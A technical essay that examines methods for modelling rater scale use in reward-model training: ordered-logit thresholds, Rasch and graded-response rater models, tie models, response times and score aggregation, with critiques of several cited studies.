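When the ordered-logit model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer 0.501 higher on average, compared with 3.827 for plain Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% fall in the severity of errors, and infer that their model goes wrong only on ambiguous pairs, where it has little confidence. The ordered-logit model also made fewer errors, 282 compared with 433.

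The size of the errors depends on the units of the reward, though their number doesn't. A theorem in the same paper shows that once a model has placed every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all its rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss further, so training would increase them forever. The researchers prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also limits the rewards because they have to fit between the thresholds. In their plots for HelpSteer3, rewards on new pairs settled between about −2 and 2 with the penalty and kept growing without it. Plain Bradley–Terry has no thresholds to penalize, so nothing comparable limits its rewards. Dividing them all by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.5 without changing which response it prefers in any pair.

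The largest errors suggest that the difference is mostly one of scale. They reached about 20 with Bradley–Terry and about 2.5 with ordered logit, but these were similar multiples of the average error (5.2 and 5.0), much as they would be if two similar sets of errors were measured in different units. A better test would divide each error by the typical gap on pairs that the model ranks correctly, which the researchers don't report. Until someone does that, the 35% fall in the number of errors is the more reliable result.

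The penalty also weakens the claim that the method learns everything from data, because a developer still picks the penalty's strength by hand. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset. This is less arbitrary than choosing every margin, since the spacing of the thresholds comes largely from the ratings.

### What the shifted labels test

Learned thresholds should correct well for a habit that all raters share. If everyone clicks one grade stronger than they mean, the thresholds can move inwards without changing the rewards.

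Afsharrad and colleagues simulated raters who consistently over- or understate their preferences by moving between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels by one level, which they call systematic shift noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%.

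However, each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the shift wasn't systematic. "Slightly better" became either "better" or a tie, never a vote for the other answer. Over thousands of pairs the moves cancel out, so scores on a benchmark that tests only the order of answers should hardly change under any sensible loss. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. More noise shouldn't help, so chance probably changes the accuracy of a single run by several points, which is as large as most of the leads in the table above.

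Even a uniform shift would not show how raters differ from one another. Suppose half the raters exaggerate and the other half understate. A single set of thresholds fitted to both groups will fall somewhere in between, and the model will treat the difference between the groups as random error. If the exaggerators judge most of the medical prompts, the reward model will learn wider gaps between medical answers.

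### Thresholds for each rater

To correct for such differences, the model has to know who gave each rating. It can then give every rater a full set of thresholds. Educational testers call this kind of model a graded-response model. Applied to raters who score single answers, it is

P(rater j gives a score of k or lower) = σ(a × (ζ − r))

where r is the answer's reward, ζ is rater j's own threshold above score k, and a measures how closely rater j's scores follow the reward. The spacing of a rater's thresholds captures any habit of favoring the ends or the middle of the scale. On a seven-point scale, this takes seven numbers for every rater.

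The many-facet Rasch model describes each rater with only one number, their severity, which shifts all of that person's thresholds by the same amount. It therefore can't correct for habits that change the spacing between thresholds.

Both models need raters whose work overlaps, to separate the raters' severity from the quality of the answers. Suppose raters answer yes or no to whether an answer is acceptable, and the log-odds of a yes are the answer's quality minus the rater's severity. The first rater accepts 73% of one batch (log-odds of 1), and the second accepts 27% of another (log-odds of −1). Both batches could have a quality of 0, with rater severities of −1 and 1, or the raters could be equally strict, with batch qualities of 1 and −1. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more ratings of the same kind won't distinguish them. But if both raters also judge a third batch and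 again accept 73% and 27%, they are judging answers of the same quality, so their severities must differ by 2 and the first explanation is correct.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has this overlap built in. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* reports that 11,143 people labeled 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions about each. Everyone got 20 ordinary comments and six from a small shared set chosen to cover the range from supportive to genocidal. The researchers put the ordinary comments in groups of four and gave each group to four people, so that chains of shared comments connected all the raters. Each person answered 260 questions, and the estimates of how severely each person rated had a reliability of 94%.

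Under this approach, a good rater is a consistent one. Two people who differ in severity are expected to give the same comment different labels, so their disagreement is no reason to remove either of them. A developer who filters out raters for disagreeing with their colleagues may be discarding severe raters whose labels a Rasch model could have used.

The same project trained a language model to predict the labels from a comment's text and the rater's severity, and converted its predictions into hate speech scores. The best version had a correlation of 0.843 with the Rasch scores, compared with 0.839 for a simpler model that predicted the scores directly from the text. Both targets included the correction for severity, so the comparison doesn't show how much that correction improved the scores.

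Developers rarely plan preference data in this way. HelpSteer2 has some of the necessary links because at least three raters scored each answer. When each answer has only one rater, a developer can assign answers at random and assume that every rater's batch is equally good on average. A reward model can also help, because it treats similar answers as if they were partly shared between raters. Both substitutes fail if one group of raters gets all the coding questions and another gets all the poems.

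AI raters need the same correction. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of 33 language models on the hate speech questions and found that more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). A developer who switches to a newer AI rater halfway through a project may therefore move the thresholds without noticing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one Rasch model to human raters' scores of summaries and another to AI raters' scores. Scales fitted separately have different zero points, so a severity of 1 on one needn't equal a severity of 1 on the other. To make their human and AI scales comparable, Sachdeva and Boudol aligned them on one question, about sentiment. The two scales put the comments in much the same order (correlation 0.916), despite the differences on individual questions.

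### Models that give ties a probability

A tie is a grade like any other, and two models from around 1970 give it a probability of its own. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper reasoned in 1967 that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. This gives

P(A wins) = σ(d − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

with a tie taking up the rest. It is the ordered-logit model with only three grades. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that ties should leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged. It gives

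P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

where a larger ν makes ties more common.

In the earlier example, three of ten raters chose A, one chose B and six called it a tie. Dropping the ties gave a gap of 1.1, and splitting them gave 0.4. If equally good answers tie half the time, the Rao–Kupper model gives 0.5 and Davidson's gives 0.8. If ν is fitted to this pair alone, Davidson's model gives 1.1, the same as dropping the ties. The gap therefore still depends on the choice of model and on the parameter that controls how common ties are.

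Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set that number by hand so that equal answers tie half the time. They trained language models to translate and summarize. Adding near-equal pairs to the data as ordinary wins and losses made the results worse, but adding the same pairs as ties, using either model of ties, did not. This is a good reason not to throw ties away, although nobody had labeled these pairs as ties. The researchers picked translations with nearly equal automatic scores, and summaries to which a trained model gave nearly equal rewards.

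The tie models also show what happens when a form has no tie button. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that raters who see a tie then pick a winner at random, and proves that this makes the fitted gaps too small. At the same tie rate as before, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61. The gap never shrinks by more than 0.51, and the order of the answers stays the same.

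Liu, Ge and Zhu propose subtracting this bias during training, which works like a margin that depends on the gap. The size of the correction depends on how often raters would have chosen a tie, but forced-choice datasets don't record that. The correction also fails if raters break ties by habit, such as always choosing the longer answer. The researchers found few human datasets that include ties, so they used AI models to supply the labels for their tests with explicit ties.

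These models also treat every tie alike, so they pull together the rewards of two proofs that a rater couldn't follow.

### Response times and other signs of strength

The time between seeing two answers and clicking on one might also show how much better the rater thinks it is, since in many experiments people choose faster when they have a strong preference. Unlike a grade, this time doesn't depend on how the rater interprets the words "slightly better", but it varies with how fast people read and how quick they are in general.

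*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing response times only within a group, such as one rater's choices. Suppose a rater made three choices, in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. Training pushes the reward gap to be largest for the first pair and smallest for the third, with all three gaps above zero. It uses only the order of the times, so a slower rater whose choices took 12, 17 and 23 seconds would have the same influence. When a group contains only one choice, the method becomes plain Bradley–Terry.

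In simulations, where Kaufmann and colleagues generated the response times themselves, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same result. When they used real response times from MultiPref, grouping the choices by rater and text length, the reward model did not improve. They suggest that this is because MultiPref's raters also had to give reasons and fill in other fields, which took up much of the recorded time. That may be right, but many other projects would have the same problem. Speed is also ambiguous, because a rater who clicks without reading will appear to have very strong preferences.

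The same method can use other signs of preference strength. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how many of each pair's four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. When they used the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear", it rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The second result matters more for scale use, because the method compared each rater's "clear" preferences only with the same rater's "slight" ones. This removed differences in where raters put the threshold between the two words but brought little benefit, perhaps partly because a two-level scale holds little information. Agreement worked better, but it requires several people to judge every pair, and it brings back the assumption that a popular preference is a strong one.

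### Combining finer scores

A developer who collects several scores for each answer usually averages them or turns them into votes. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked whether a method that learns about individual raters could get equally good results with fewer people. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then tried to predict the answers of 19 of them from the answers of some of the other 20. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards the typical pattern. The other was a small neural network that took as input both the scores and which rater gave each one.

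On the eleven-point scale, the network needed about 54% fewer people than averaging did to predict equally well. On a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer, or ten people instead of eighteen. On a two-point scale it needed about seventeen instead of eighteen. The savings are larger on finer scales because those scales reveal more about raters' habits. If a harsh rater gives a −1, other people probably liked the item, and a network that has learned this can treat the −1 as a good sign. Much of that information is lost when raters can only answer positive or negative.

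Kagrecha and colleagues estimate a smaller saving for reward models. To predict which side people would choose, the network needed 29% fewer raters on a five-point scale, but it also needs extra ratings for training. In their example, averaging 20 scores for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 scores. The network takes 14 scores per item plus another 20 for each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in all, which is 20% fewer.

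That figure assumes the same people rate everything, which isn't possible in a large project, and few developers would pay for 20 scores per item. The shorter scales were also artificial. The researchers made them by merging points on the eleven-point scale, but the French ballots showed that people use a scale differently when it has more grades. The network also learned to predict how a typical group would score an item. If the whole group reads the scale in a way the developer didn't intend, the network will reproduce that reading with fewer people.

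### When a threshold hides a value

All these methods assume that raters judge the same quality and differ only in how they report it. If this assumption is wrong, the extra parameters can do harm.

Suppose ten people score a chatbot's answers about recreational drugs from 1 to 5. Seven give a typical answer a 4. The other three think a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, and give it a 2. If this is the only topic they rate, a Rasch model will treat the three as severe raters and adjust their scores upwards. All ten will then appear to agree that the answer is good, and the adjusted data will have lost the three raters' objection, which may have been the most important information in the ratings.

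If the same three people also rate recipes, and score them like everyone else, severity alone can no longer explain their low scores. The model will fit their ratings badly, which should alert the developer. But a developer who wants a better fit could give each rater a separate severity for each topic, and the objection would disappear again. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch's followers instead keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions. This seems the better habit for human ratings of AI answers, even though the usual practice in machine learning is to add parameters until the predictions improve.

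Graded-response models have a further problem when raters understand a word differently. Suppose seven of ten raters take "helpful" to mean informative and three take it to mean supportive. The model fits the single quality that best explains all the scores, which will be close to informativeness. The three raters' scores follow that quality only loosely, so the model assigns each of them a low value of a and gives their ratings less weight, as if they were unreliable. This happens even if the three are perfectly consistent and use the word as the developer intended.

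*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* instead sorts annotators of racist text into groups with similar labeling patterns and scores every text separately on each group's own severity scale. Thresholds account for differences within a group, and the separate scores preserve differences between groups. A reward model still has to produce one number, so someone has to decide how much each group should count. The groups also come from patterns in the labels, which can't show whether two groups hold different values or only read the question differently.
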